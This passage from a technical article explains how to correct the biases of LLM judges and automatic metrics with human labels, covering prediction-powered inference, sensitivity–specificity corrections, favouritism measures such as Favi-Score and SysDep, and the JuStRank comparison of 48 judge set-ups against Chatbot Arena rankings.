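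| Comparisons judged | Judge's expected margin | 95% range from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ash by 17.5 points | ±27 |
| 400 | Ash by 17.5 points | ±8.5 |
| 10,000 | Ash by 17.5 points | ±1.7 |

The bias is 27.5 points in every row. With 40 comparisons, the range is wide enough to leave the winner in doubt. With 10,000, the range is so narrow that the judge's choice of winner seems certain, even though it is wrong.

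### Subtracting the judge's average error

Removing the bias takes human labels, but only on a sample:

1. The judge gives verdicts on a large number of comparisons, N.
2. The builder draws n more comparisons at random from the same source, and both the judge and people give verdicts on them.
3. On those n comparisons, the builder averages the judge's score minus the human score, with +1, 0 and −1 for a win, tie and loss as before. This average estimates the bias.
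4. The builder subtracts it from the judge's average on the N comparisons.

With J for the judge's scores, H for the human ones and a bar for an average,

corrected margin = J̄_N − (J̄_n − H̄_n).

Suppose people label 400 comparisons of Ash and Birch, and the verdicts fall in the same proportions as in the original 40. The judge's mean error is then 27.5 points in Ash's favour, which is the shift (1 − a)Φ from the Favi-Score section. If the judge puts Ash 16 points ahead on 10,000 other comparisons, the corrected margin is 16 − 27.5 = −11.5 points, so Birch is ahead.

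The correction is right on average however bad the judge is, because the two judge averages have the same expected value and cancel. Its variance is

Var(J) / N + Var(J − H) / n.

Judge verdicts cost little, so collecting many of them can make the first term tiny. The second term depends on how much the judge's errors vary from one comparison to the next, not on their average. In the example, Var(J − H) is 0.45 and Var(H) is 0.69. The corrected margin has a 95% range of ±6.8 points, compared with ±8.1 from the same 400 human labels alone.

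### Why the saving depends on correlation

Plain subtraction can backfire. If the judge's verdicts are mostly noise, J − H varies more than H does, and the builder would do better to ignore the judge. A weight, λ, deals with this:

corrected margin = H̄_n + λ(J̄_N − J̄_n).

This starts from the human margin on the labelled sample and adjusts it if the judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was unusually favorable to one system. Setting λ to 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. Statisticians call J a control variate, a quantity that is easy to measure, is correlated with the harder one, and has an average that is already known accurately.

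When N is much larger than n, the variance is

[Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, J) + λ² Var(J)] / n.

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(H, J) / Var(J). It then equals (1 − ρ²) Var(H) / n, where ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores, so n labels give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) labels without the judge. This multiplies the effective number of labels by 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5, by 1.96 at 0.7, and by 5.3 at 0.9. For Ash and Birch, the correlation is 0.69 and the best weight is 0.66, so the multiplier is about 1.9.

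A judge can have a high agreement rate with people and still correlate poorly with them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% can be unbiased and still save no human labels. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are good and a judge passes 95% of them at random. It agrees with people 90.5% of the time and gets the model's score right, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good. The builder can't rely on the lack of bias either, because confirming it takes as many human labels as measuring the model's score directly.

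The method is older than LLM judges. Dorner and colleagues trace it to a 2018 paper by Chaganty and colleagues, who combined human ratings with automatic metrics but gained only about 10% in efficiency. In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more general framework, prediction-powered inference (PPI). A refinement called PPI++ sets λ from the data.

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) applied PPI++ to model evaluation, including Bradley–Terry rankings. Their version fits the models' strengths to the human verdicts, adds the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled comparisons, and subtracts its verdicts on the labelled ones, giving both sets of judge verdicts the weight λ. They tested it on 3,355 Chatbot Arena comparisons that had both an expert's preference and GPT-4's, treating only 25 of the expert preferences as known. GPT-4's preferences alone tended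 to exaggerate the gaps between models, and the 25 human labels alone gave imprecise estimates. Combining them gave more accurate estimates with narrower intervals. In their experiments, the effective number of human labels rose by up to 50%, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts could give estimates as precise as 150 labels alone.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method working from a random labelled sample and a set of pass-or-fail verdicts can save more than PPI with the best λ. They use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general floor on the variance of unbiased estimates, and find that this method already reaches it. The correlation therefore limits the saving.

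Their main theorem limits the correlation ρ. Let b be the share of a model's answers that are good, and let the agreement rate be the share of the judge's verdicts that match the human ones. If the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 1/2. Each human label used with the judge is then worth at most two used without it, so the judge saves at most half of the labels.

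Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are good, and the judge is also right 90 times out of 100. At best, it fails all 10 bad answers and wrongly fails 10 good ones. Every answer it passes is then good, but an answer it fails is as likely to be good as bad, because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model does. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

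The proof replaces each verdict with r, the probability that an answer with that verdict is good. In the example, r is 1 for a pass and 0.5 for a fail. This only rescales the verdicts, so the correlation stays the same size. The mean squared error of r as a prediction is the average of r(1 − r), and

ρ² = 1 − (mean squared error) / [b(1 − b)].

Someone who guessed "good" with probability r would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), so their error rate, D, is twice the mean squared error. Dorner and colleagues prove that D is at least 1 − b whenever the agreement rate lies between 50% and b. Substituting this bound gives ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b), which is at most 1/2 because b is at most 1.

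The limit loosens gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, with ε below 1, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge with half the model's error rate could at best cut that number to a quarter.

In practice, savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its single best answer raised the factor slightly, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge.

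The theorem does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a strong judge evaluates weaker models. It also does not rule out using biased estimates, which can have a smaller total error when labels are very scarce.

The theorem's condition also often fails in head-to-head comparisons, where b is a model's win rate. For two evenly matched models b is 50%, so the theorem doesn't cover any judge that does better than a coin toss. The correlation formula still applies. If there are no ties and the judge is equally accurate whichever model wins, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the judge's accuracy, and the judge makes each human label worth two only once its accuracy reaches 85.4%. The 85% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 without ties would make each label worth 1.96. In Dorner and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, the value came close to two for some models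 and never passed it.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

PPI needs labelled examples that resemble the test. If the labels come from an easier set of prompts, the average error may be different there. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity q₀, the share of bad answers it fails. If the judge passes a share p of all answers, the estimated share of good answers is

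θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If half of a model's answers are good, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them. The formula recovers the true rate, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out when a model's true score is 75%. It overrates every model below that score and underrates every model above it.

Now suppose the labelled answers came from an easier set on which the model scored 75%. The judge's average error there is zero, so plain subtraction would leave the 60% estimate unchanged. The sensitivity and specificity formula still gives 50%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

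This robustness makes the estimate less precise, because Lee and colleagues' formula ignores the share of good answers in the labelled sample, which PPI uses. By their variance formula, 200 labels split equally between good and bad answers give a 95% range of about ±9 points in this example, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Having people grade 200 random answers, with no judge, would give ±7. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85.4% before the corrected judge can give a narrower range than human grading alone, and even then only for models with scores near 50%.

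Lee and colleagues estimated these rates for seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons. None was accurate enough to beat human-only grading, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. In a separate trial on six older Arena models, the correction brought GPT-4.1-mini's average bias close to zero. The intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

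*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two error rates in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. An extension allows the judge's performance to vary between groups of outputs.

### When the judge plays favourites

When a judge favours some models, its sensitivity and specificity can differ from model to model, so it is unsafe to measure them once and reuse them for every model, whichever correction the builder uses. In the invented data, the judge's mean error was 27.5 points towards Ash against Birch, 6.7 towards Ash against Cedar, and zero for Birch against Cedar. Pooling all 100 comparisons gives an average error of 13 points towards the model that comes first in the alphabet. Subtracting 13 from the judge's margin for Ash and Birch leaves Ash 4.5 points ahead, which is still the wrong winner. The same correction would halve Birch's lead over Cedar,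 which the judge had got right.

Fiedler found a severe case of this in a test on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judge, Mistral Large, decided whether each model's reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the model's final answer. It passed 98.8% of Qwen 2.5 7B's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate.

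| Method | Labels | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, measured on Qwen only | One set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, measured on each model | Two sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ for each model | One set's worth, shared between the models | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

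Reusing Qwen's error rates made the estimate much worse than leaving it uncorrected. The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which was only 0.38 for this judge on Qwen's answers, so any mismatch in the rates is multiplied by more than 2.5. Measuring the rates separately removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ found the right winner but overshot the true value, which fell outside its interval. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most pleasing answer.

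Comparing the judge's error rates on different models can show whether a shared correction is unsafe, but this requires human labels for every model, so reusing the correction saves much less labeling. The check can also miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the difference in q₀ + q₁ − 1 between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

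So each system needs its own labels. Two systems need twice as many labels as one, and the 22 systems in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' anchor experiment would need 22 sets. Splitting a fixed budget 22 ways instead would make each system's range about 4.7 times as wide.

Measuring every pair of systems separately takes far more human labels. Estimating Ash's margin over Birch to within 5 points would take about 1,060 labels without the judge and 560 with it. At 560 labels per pair, the 231 pairs among 22 systems would need about 129,000. Boyeau and colleagues' Bradley–Terry method needs fewer, because each labelled comparison helps to rate two models, and models that were not compared directly are linked through common opponents. The judge still reduces the number of labels by a constant factor at best, and the number needed grows with the number of systems.

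### Choosing which items to label

Builders can also need fewer human labels if they focus them on close pairs, where a judge's errors can most easily change the winner.

Within a pair, a builder might want people to label the comparisons on which the judge seems least certain. The sample is then unrepresentative, so a simple average of the judge's errors gives a biased estimate. The standard remedy is to weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the uncertain comparisons are twice as likely to be chosen as the others, each one counts half as much.

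The sensitivity and specificity correction requires choosing how many good and bad answers to label. Lee and colleagues find that, for an accurate judge, the best ratio of bad to good is roughly (1/p − 1) times the square root of (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁), where p is the share of answers the judge passes, and 1 − q₀ and 1 − q₁ are its error rates on bad and good answers. If a judge passes 80% of answers and errs three times as often on bad ones as on good ones, the best ratio is about 43 bad answers per 100 good ones. Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the procedure starts with a pilot of, for example, 10 labels of each kind.

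*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones, using other LLM judges to choose which items people label. The method draws 20 random subsets of the dataset and computes the judge's correlation with the other LLMs on each. People then label the subset whose correlation is closest to the one for the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with labeling one random subset, or equivalently, achieved the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels.

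The method gives up unbiasedness to lower total error, and it assumes that disagreements among LLMs are a good guide to disagreements between LLMs and people. If all the LLMs favor long answers, a subset can match perfectly without revealing that problem. A good estimate of the judge's correlation with people also does not show which system the judge's errors help.

### Intervals for a model with no human labels

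New models often have no human labels. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) estimates how far a judge's rating of such a model might be from the human rating, using the judge's record on older models. The study covers 55 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and rates them on the Elo scale, here a rescaled Bradley–Terry strength.

Their method, split conformal prediction, takes the absolute difference between each older model's judge-based and human ratings and divides it by the standard error of the judge-based rating. With 54 older models and a target of 90%, the 50th smallest of these ratios becomes the multiplier for a new model's standard error. If the multiplier is 4, and the judge rates a new model at 1,300 with a standard error of 10, the interval runs from 1,260 to 1,340. An interval based on the standard error alone would be far too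 narrow, because the standard error measures only the random variation from which comparisons were run, not any bias that recurs in all of them.

With ordinary win, tie and loss verdicts, the typical interval was 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. Models 132 points apart would split their comparisons 68 to 32, so intervals this wide cannot separate close competitors. Much of the width arose because all eight judges tended to overrate strong models and underrate weak ones. Random errors would instead have shrunk the gaps between models.

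Kargi and Salinas reduced the problem by using the size of the difference between the judge's scores. A narrow win counts as, for example, a 55% chance of being better instead of a full win. This cut the average distance from the human ratings to 17.9 points, compared with 27.5 to 63.4 for ordinary verdicts, and made the intervals much narrower.

The 90% guarantee requires the new model to be exchangeable with the old ones, which in effect means that any of the models was equally likely to be the new one. A model trained to score well with the judge would break this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies on average over models, not to each one. If three of the 55 models came from the judge's own developer and the judge overrated all three, the intervals could miss all three and still cover 52 of the 55, or 95%.

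## Re-analysed human ratings of translation, summary and dialogue systems

Correcting a judge's scores with human labels can go wrong when the judge's errors differ from one system to the next. The first studies of how often errors differ this way reused existing human ratings. Researchers in translation, summarization and dialogue had paid people to rate system outputs for years, and running an automatic metric on the same outputs showed which systems its errors helped. Nearly all of these metrics predate LLM judges, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

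### Errors that more test items do not fix

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied why metrics pick the wrong system, using 1,324 pairs of translation systems from four years of WMT contests and 136 pairs of summarizers from SummEval, a collection of expert ratings of news summaries. They resampled the data 10,000 times to split each metric's error rate into three parts. The first comes from noise in the human ratings, and the second from chance in which test items the metric scored. The third is bias, the share of pairs on which the metric would still pick the wrong system with an unlimited test set.

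| Metric | Task | Wrong winners | Share of pairs wrong through bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Translation | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| BLEU | Translation | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| ROUGE | Summaries | 29.6% | 29.4% |

Almost all of the error is bias, so a larger test set would barely help.

By contrast, if human raters are unbiased, their average rating is right in the long run but varies a lot in small samples. Across the translation data, BERTScore picked winners about as accurately as 600 human ratings per system. Detecting a one-point difference on the 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 ratings, even from an ideal rater who always gave each translation its true score. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were less than three points apart.

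A metric can therefore be more accurate than a small human study when two systems are close in quality. It can also show a statistically significant difference that is wrong. BERTScore results differed significantly for over half of the pairs whose human ratings did not. Wei and Jia acknowledge that they assume the raters are unbiased. Many were crowdworkers, who are known to score translations differently from professional linguists, and any bias the raters shared would count as bias in the metric.

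### Favouritism in four datasets

Wei and Jia's bias figure shows the share of pairs a metric gets wrong but not which systems those errors favour. Von Däniken and colleagues measured this favouritism on four existing datasets with the Favi-Score, which is the average change in the margin per error.

| Dataset | Systems | Ratings per pair | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 6, one of them human | 50 | DEB, GRADE, HolisticEval, MAUDE, USL-H |
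| News summaries (SummEval) | 16 | 100 | BERTScore, BLANC, CIDEr, ROUGE-L, S3, SummaQA, SUPERT |
| WMT 2021, English–German | 11, three of them human | 500 | BLEU, BLEURT, COMET, C-SPEC |
| WMT 2022, English–German | 9, one of them human | 1,315 | BLEU, BLEURT, COMET-22, UniTE, MetricX-XL, GPT-3.5 |

GPT-3.5 was the only LLM judge. It read a source sentence with two translations and chose one or neither. The other metrics score one output at a time, so the output with the higher score won and only identical scores counted as a tie.

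Every metric showed some favouritism. The translation metrics showed less of it, while the summary metrics showed more and varied more from pair to pair. The study averaged the size of the score and ignored its direction, which weakens the finding that every metric showed favouritism, because the average can be zero only if a metric matches the human margin exactly on every pair. If a metric with no leaning made 25 errors on each chatbot pair, chance alone would give it an average between 0.16 and 0.32, depending on how many of the errors were full reversals. On WMT 2022, which has much larger samples, chance would add only 0.03 to 0.05. Sample size may partly explain why the translation metrics looked better.

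Favi-Scores tended to be larger for pairs of systems where the metric ranked the wrong system higher. The rank correlation between the size of the score and system-level agreement was −0.25. This correlation is weak because the metric's ranking also depends on its error rate and on how far ahead the better system was in the human ratings.

The correlation with sample-level sign accuracy was −0.01. Von Däniken and colleagues take this as a sign that the two measures capture different things, which is true by definition. But the accuracies in this study depend heavily on how often raters called ties. GPT-3.5 had the highest sample-level accuracy on WMT 2022, at 34.8%, while Deutsch and colleagues got 53.4% on that year's full English–German data by predicting a tie for every pair.

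The same goes for BERTScore's 5% accuracy on the consistency of summaries. BERTScore almost never gives two summaries the same score. If it correctly ranked at least half of the pairs that raters scored differently, the raters must have tied on at least 90% of comparisons. In that case, most of its "errors" were choices between summaries that people had scored as equal, which makes its 79% accuracy on system pairs less surprising.

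### COMET-22 and the human translation

The study's main example is COMET-22 on the WMT 2022 data. Von Däniken and colleagues ranked the nine systems once from the human ratings and once from COMET-22's, and recorded a win only where a sign test found a significant difference. The two sets of results agreed in 61.1% of cases, which would be 22 of the 36 pairs.

COMET-22 did not necessarily pick the wrong winner in the other 14 pairs, because a pair also counts as a disagreement if only one of the two sources shows a significant difference. A metric that almost never ties will readily show one. BLEU had the lowest system-level sign accuracy on this dataset, at 70%, so COMET-22's must have been higher than 61.1%.

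Some of the disagreements were serious, though. Human raters put the system Online-W and a human translation called ref-B at the top. COMET-22 ranked ref-B much lower than the raters did, and ranked the system QUARTZ_TuneReranking much higher. COMET-22's Favi-Score was against ref-B in every pairing with another system.

Random errors would also hurt a top entry, because they shrink every lead, but they should not push it below systems that people rated worse. COMET-22's errors also hurt M2M100, which came last in both rankings, whereas random errors should have helped it. Tie-breaking could explain why a weak system lost ground, but it should have helped ref-B. Neither random errors nor tie-breaking, which treat all systems alike, can explain both results, so the two results together are much better evidence of real favouritism than a non-zero average.

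The ratings don't show the cause, but there is a plausible one for QUARTZ. COMET comes from Unbabel, a translation company. *Quality-Aware Machine Translation* describes an Unbabel project, also called QUARTZ, that used COMET to give a translation system information about the quality of its own output. An Unbabel release note describes a tool that came out of the project, which drafts many translations and keeps the one that COMET scores best against the rest. If the WMT entry worked this way, COMET-22 scored translations that an earlier version of COMET had helped select. Testing this would require ratings of the same system with and without COMET-based selection.

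BLEU and GPT-3.5 also underrated the human translations in ref-B. The dialogue metric DEB rated human replies far lower than people did, although another dialogue metric, MAUDE, did not. One possible reason for the low BLEU and COMET-22 scores is that these metrics compare each translation with a reference by a different human translator, and a good translation can be worded differently from the reference. GPT-3.5 scored translations without a reference, so its low scores need another explanation.

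Position bias is one possible explanation for GPT-3.5's apparent favouritism against ref-B. Von Däniken and colleagues showed it each pair in alphabetical order of the systems' names, which would usually have put ref-B second. When they reversed the order, only 69% of the verdicts stayed the same. The main analysis used one order, so any leaning towards the first translation would appear in the Favi-Score as favouritism against ref-B. Some of GPT-3.5's Favi-Score of 0.229, the highest of the WMT 2022 metrics, may therefore reflect the order of the translations rather than which system wrote them. GPT-3.5 picked the right winner for 85.2% of pairs.

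### How much favouritism is left in the Online-W example?

Online-W's lead over JDExploreAcademy grows from 5.5 to 15.3 points. If the human ties were split in the same ratio as the decisive verdicts, that would explain most of the growth, as shown in the Favi-Score section.

That calculation generously assumed that COMET-22 ranked every decisive pair correctly. Results from Deutsch and colleagues imply that it ranked about 68% of them correctly on the full English–German data. This figure comes from its score of 0.366 on a version of Kendall's tau that skips human ties and counts the metric's own ties as errors. The table compares three even-handed metrics with COMET-22's actual lead.

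| Even-handed metric | Expected lead | Left over from 15.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all decisive pairs, splits ties in the human ratio | 12.8 | 2.5 |
| Right on 68% of decisive pairs, splits ties in the human ratio | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| Right on 68% of decisive pairs, and just as noisy on ties | 4.7 | 10.6 |

With 1,315 comparisons, each expected lead has a standard error of two to three points. The leftover is small enough to be due to chance in the first row, but it is about four standard errors in the last row.

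The answer depends on whether the translations that human raters tied are truly equal. If Online-W's are slightly better, a good metric should detect the difference, and little favouritism may remain. If they are equal, even the third metric gives Online-W too much credit. In three-quarters of the tied pairs in the full data, COMET-22 was scoring two translations in which the expert raters had marked no errors. The example is therefore weak evidence that COMET-22 favours Online-W.

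### When the same score stands for different quality

The follow-up study, *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, looks for the source of such errors in the metric scores. Comparing systems by their average scores assumes that a score of 0.7, for example, corresponds to the same human-rated quality whichever system produced the translation. Von Däniken and colleagues tested this assumption on WMT 2023 data with XCOMET, the metric that correlated best with human ratings that year.

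For each system k, they estimated a function f_k(m), the average human rating of its translations that have metric score m. They also estimated one global function, f_G, from all the systems together. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. If four translations in order of metric score have human ratings of 1, 3, 2 and 4, the fitted values are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, because 3 and 2 are in the wrong order and are both replaced by their average.

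The human rating scale starts at 0 for a flawless translation and goes down with each error. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, which human raters ranked best, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, which they ranked worst.

The expected deviation of a system is then

ED(k) = average of f_G(m) over the system's translations − the system's average human rating.

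A positive value means the metric overrates the system. SysDep, the measure of system dependence, is the largest deviation minus the smallest. Among the 15 Chinese–English systems, the deviations ran from −0.82 for Lan-BridgeMT to 1.996 for NLLB-Greedy, which gives a SysDep of 2.816. NLLB-Greedy rose from 15th place to 12th, and Lan-BridgeMT lost first place to GPT-4.

A system's rank depends on its competitors' deviations as well as its own. Online-A had the smallest deviation, −0.027, but fell two places because XCOMET overrated its close competitors.

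### A noisy metric also scores high on SysDep

The deviations closely follow human-rated quality, with XCOMET underrating the best systems and overrating the worst. A metric that treats all systems alike would show the same pattern if its scores were noisy, because a very high score would then often be partly luck. The global curve therefore pulls extreme scores towards the overall average, which lowers the scores of good systems and raises those of poor ones.

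The size of this effect is easy to estimate, although the paper does not do so. If the relationship is a straight line and the noise is the same for every system, then

ED(k) = (1 − r²) × (average human rating of all systems − average human rating of system k),

where r is the correlation between metric and human scores. For a metric that is pure noise, r is 0 and SysDep equals the whole gap between the best and worst systems, which was 4.47 points for Chinese–English. The WMT organizers had included a baseline that scores each system by its name, the most extreme case of unequal treatment, and its SysDep was 4.53. The measure can hardly tell a metric that looks only at the name from one that rolls dice.

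XCOMET's correlation with human ratings was 0.65. If this is Pearson's correlation, the formula predicts a SysDep of about 2.6 from noise alone, compared with the 2.8 observed. The table gives the prediction for five systems. The prediction includes 0.38 points for XCOMET's average overrating of the systems, probably because people rated only 1,177 of the 1,976 passages that XCOMET scored.

| System | Human rank | XCOMET rank | Measured deviation | Predicted from noise | Difference |
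|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | 1 | 2 | −0.82 | −0.84 | +0.02 |
| HW-TSC | 5 | 3 | 0.32 | −0.09 | +0.41 |
| ONLINE-M | 12 | 15 | 0.53 | 1.09 | −0.56 |
| ANVITA | 13 | 13 | 1.48 | 1.46 | +0.01 |
| NLLB-Greedy | 15 | 12 | 2.00 | 1.75 | +0.25 |

The differences in the last column are more likely to reflect unequal treatment. Across all 15 systems they span about 1 point, roughly a third of the published SysDep, with HW-TSC and ONLINE-M at the extremes. Most of NLLB-Greedy's large deviation is what a fair but noisy metric would produce. It gained three places partly because XCOMET scored ONLINE-M too low and the bottom four systems had almost the same XCOMET average.

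Von Däniken and colleagues checked for noise. They split one system's ratings into random halves ten times, treated the 20 halves as separate systems and computed SysDep again. The highest value for XCOMET on Chinese–English was 0.68, well below 2.8, so they concluded that the metric treats systems differently. But the halves all have nearly the same average quality, so this check cannot detect an effect that grows with differences in quality. On English–German, where fewer passages had human ratings, some metrics failed even this check.

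### Have researchers applied these measures to current LLM judges?

No study of a current LLM judge appears to have reported a Favi-Score or a SysDep value. The original papers each include one older LLM judge. The one in the SysDep study was GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors. Its SysDep of 1.58 on Chinese–English was the lowest of all the metrics, though that may only mean its scores followed human quality ratings more closely. On English–German it scored 2.57, less than the 2.89 that splitting a single system's ratings could produce.

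Later work on LLM judges uses related measures. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) cite the Favi-Score but do not use it because it ignores a judge's overall accuracy. Instead, they average the difference between a system's win rate according to the judge and its win rate according to people. If there are no ties, that difference is half of (1 − a)Φ, the shift in the margin per comparison. Han and Kim report how much higher or lower each judge scores each developer's models than people do.

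The measure most similar to SysDep is in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), which compares a judge's precision on one model with its precision across all models. Precision is the share of the answers a judge passes that are right. This comparison has the same weakness as SysDep. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Its precision is 97% on a model that is right 80% of the time and 86% on a model that is right 40% of the time, so the judge seems too generous to the weaker model.

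Fiedler's comparison of Qwen and Gemma avoided this by using the judge's sensitivity, which is measured only on right answers. An even-handed judge has the same sensitivity for every model, apart from chance. SysDep could be changed in a similar way, to compare metric scores across systems for translations with the same human rating. Noise in the human ratings would then cause a similar distortion, but a smaller one if several people rated each translation.

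## Judges tested against human votes and human leaderboards

Chatbot Arena has collected well over a million human votes, which gives researchers a human ranking to test current LLM judges against. Some studies compare a judge's final ranking of models with Arena's. Others give the judge the same individual comparisons that people voted on, which Arena calls "battles".

### 48 judges against one leaderboard

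JuStRank, a benchmark by Gera and colleagues, tests 48 judge set-ups on answers from 63 systems to the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard. Forty of the set-ups combine ten LLMs with four judging prompts. Depending on the prompt, the LLM scores the answer from 0 to 100, rates it from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", judges whether it is good (the score is the probability the model gives "yes"), or compares it with an answer by GPT-4. The other eight set-ups are reward models, which developers train to give each answer a single quality score.

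The human ranking comes from about 300,000 Arena votes on hard English prompts and includes 59 of the systems. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with the verbal rating scale, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which means it reversed the human order for about one in twelve pairs of systems. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82.

The choice of prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Mistral Large reached 0.81 with the verbal scale but 0.37 with the "yes" probability. The method of turning scores into a ranking, such as averaging or fitting a Bradley–Terry model, made no significant difference.

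### Decisiveness and bias

Many judges exaggerated the gaps between systems. When people preferred one system in about 80% of battles, for example, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it in more than 90%. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness, and they measure it by fitting a curve that predicts the judge's win rate from the human win rate w:

F(w; α) = ∫₀ʷ [t(1 − t)]^(α−1) dt / ∫₀¹ [t(1 − t)]^(α−1) dt.

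The cumulative beta distribution, with both parameters set to α, maps human win rates to the judge's. At α = 1 the two match, and higher values of α push the judge's win rates towards 0% or 100%.

| Human win rate | Judge's win rate at α = 1 | At α = 2 | At α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

When α is a whole number, F(w; α) is the chance that a system wins most of 2α − 1 independent battles if it wins each one with probability w. A judge with α = 5 therefore picks the stronger system about as often as that system would win a best-of-nine series of battles decided by human voters. The paper does not mention this interpretation.

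The fitted values ran from 0.6 to 5.5 and were above 1 in 42 of the 48 set-ups. Random errors would have the opposite effect, because they pull win rates towards 50%. Gera and colleagues suggest that the differing tastes of Arena's voters make the human win rates less extreme, or that judges may rely on shortcuts to recognize answers from strong systems. They lean towards the second explanation because decisiveness varied so much between judges, but they could not settle the question.

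Decisiveness by itself never changes the winner of a pair, because the curve always passes through 50%. To find errors that could, Gera and colleagues compare the judge's win rates with the curve's predictions. The bias towards system s is

B′(s) = average over opponents of [judge's win rate for s − F(human win rate for s; α)].

Suppose people prefer a system to its only opponent 60% of the time, and a judge with α = 5 prefers it 80% of the time. Of the 20-point difference, decisiveness accounts for 13 points and bias for the other 7. The standard deviation of B′ across all systems, called δ, summarizes how unevenly the judge treats them.

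| Judge and prompt | Tau | α | δ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, verbal scale | 0.82 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Mistral Large, verbal scale | 0.81 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "yes" probability | 0.74 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, comparison with GPT-4 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| Mistral Large, "yes" probability | 0.37 | 1.2 | 12.3 |

(Tau here is for Bradley–Terry rankings, which is why Qwen's is slightly below its best.)

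Judges with a higher α tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55 with tau), and those with a higher δ tended to rank them worse (−0.56). The two traits were almost unrelated, and together they account for about 58% of the variation in tau. Part of the benefit of decisiveness may be a lack of noise, because random errors both lower a judge's α and worsen its ranking of systems.

A judge can also have a low δ without being good. If it picked winners at random, every system would have a win rate near 50%, the fitted curve would be almost flat, and δ would be close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest δ of all 48 set-ups and an α below 1, so this effect may partly explain its score.

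Most judges strongly favoured Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They tended to rank GPT-4-0613 lower than people did, giving it a median rank of 38 when it came 27th in the human ranking. These shared errors are hard to interpret because people and judges rated different answers. Arena's data did not include the text of the battles, so the judges rated answers to 500 other prompts, which Arena-Hard's builders had chosen to resemble those of Arena users. If Athene-70B did especially well on those prompts, even a perfect judge would appear to favour it.

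The study found no consistent self-preference. In 20 set-ups the judge was also one of the ranked systems, and in four of these it rated its own model significantly too high. The result depended on the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B raised its own win rate by 16 points with the verbal scale and lowered it by 5 points in comparisons with GPT-4.

### Closely matched systems

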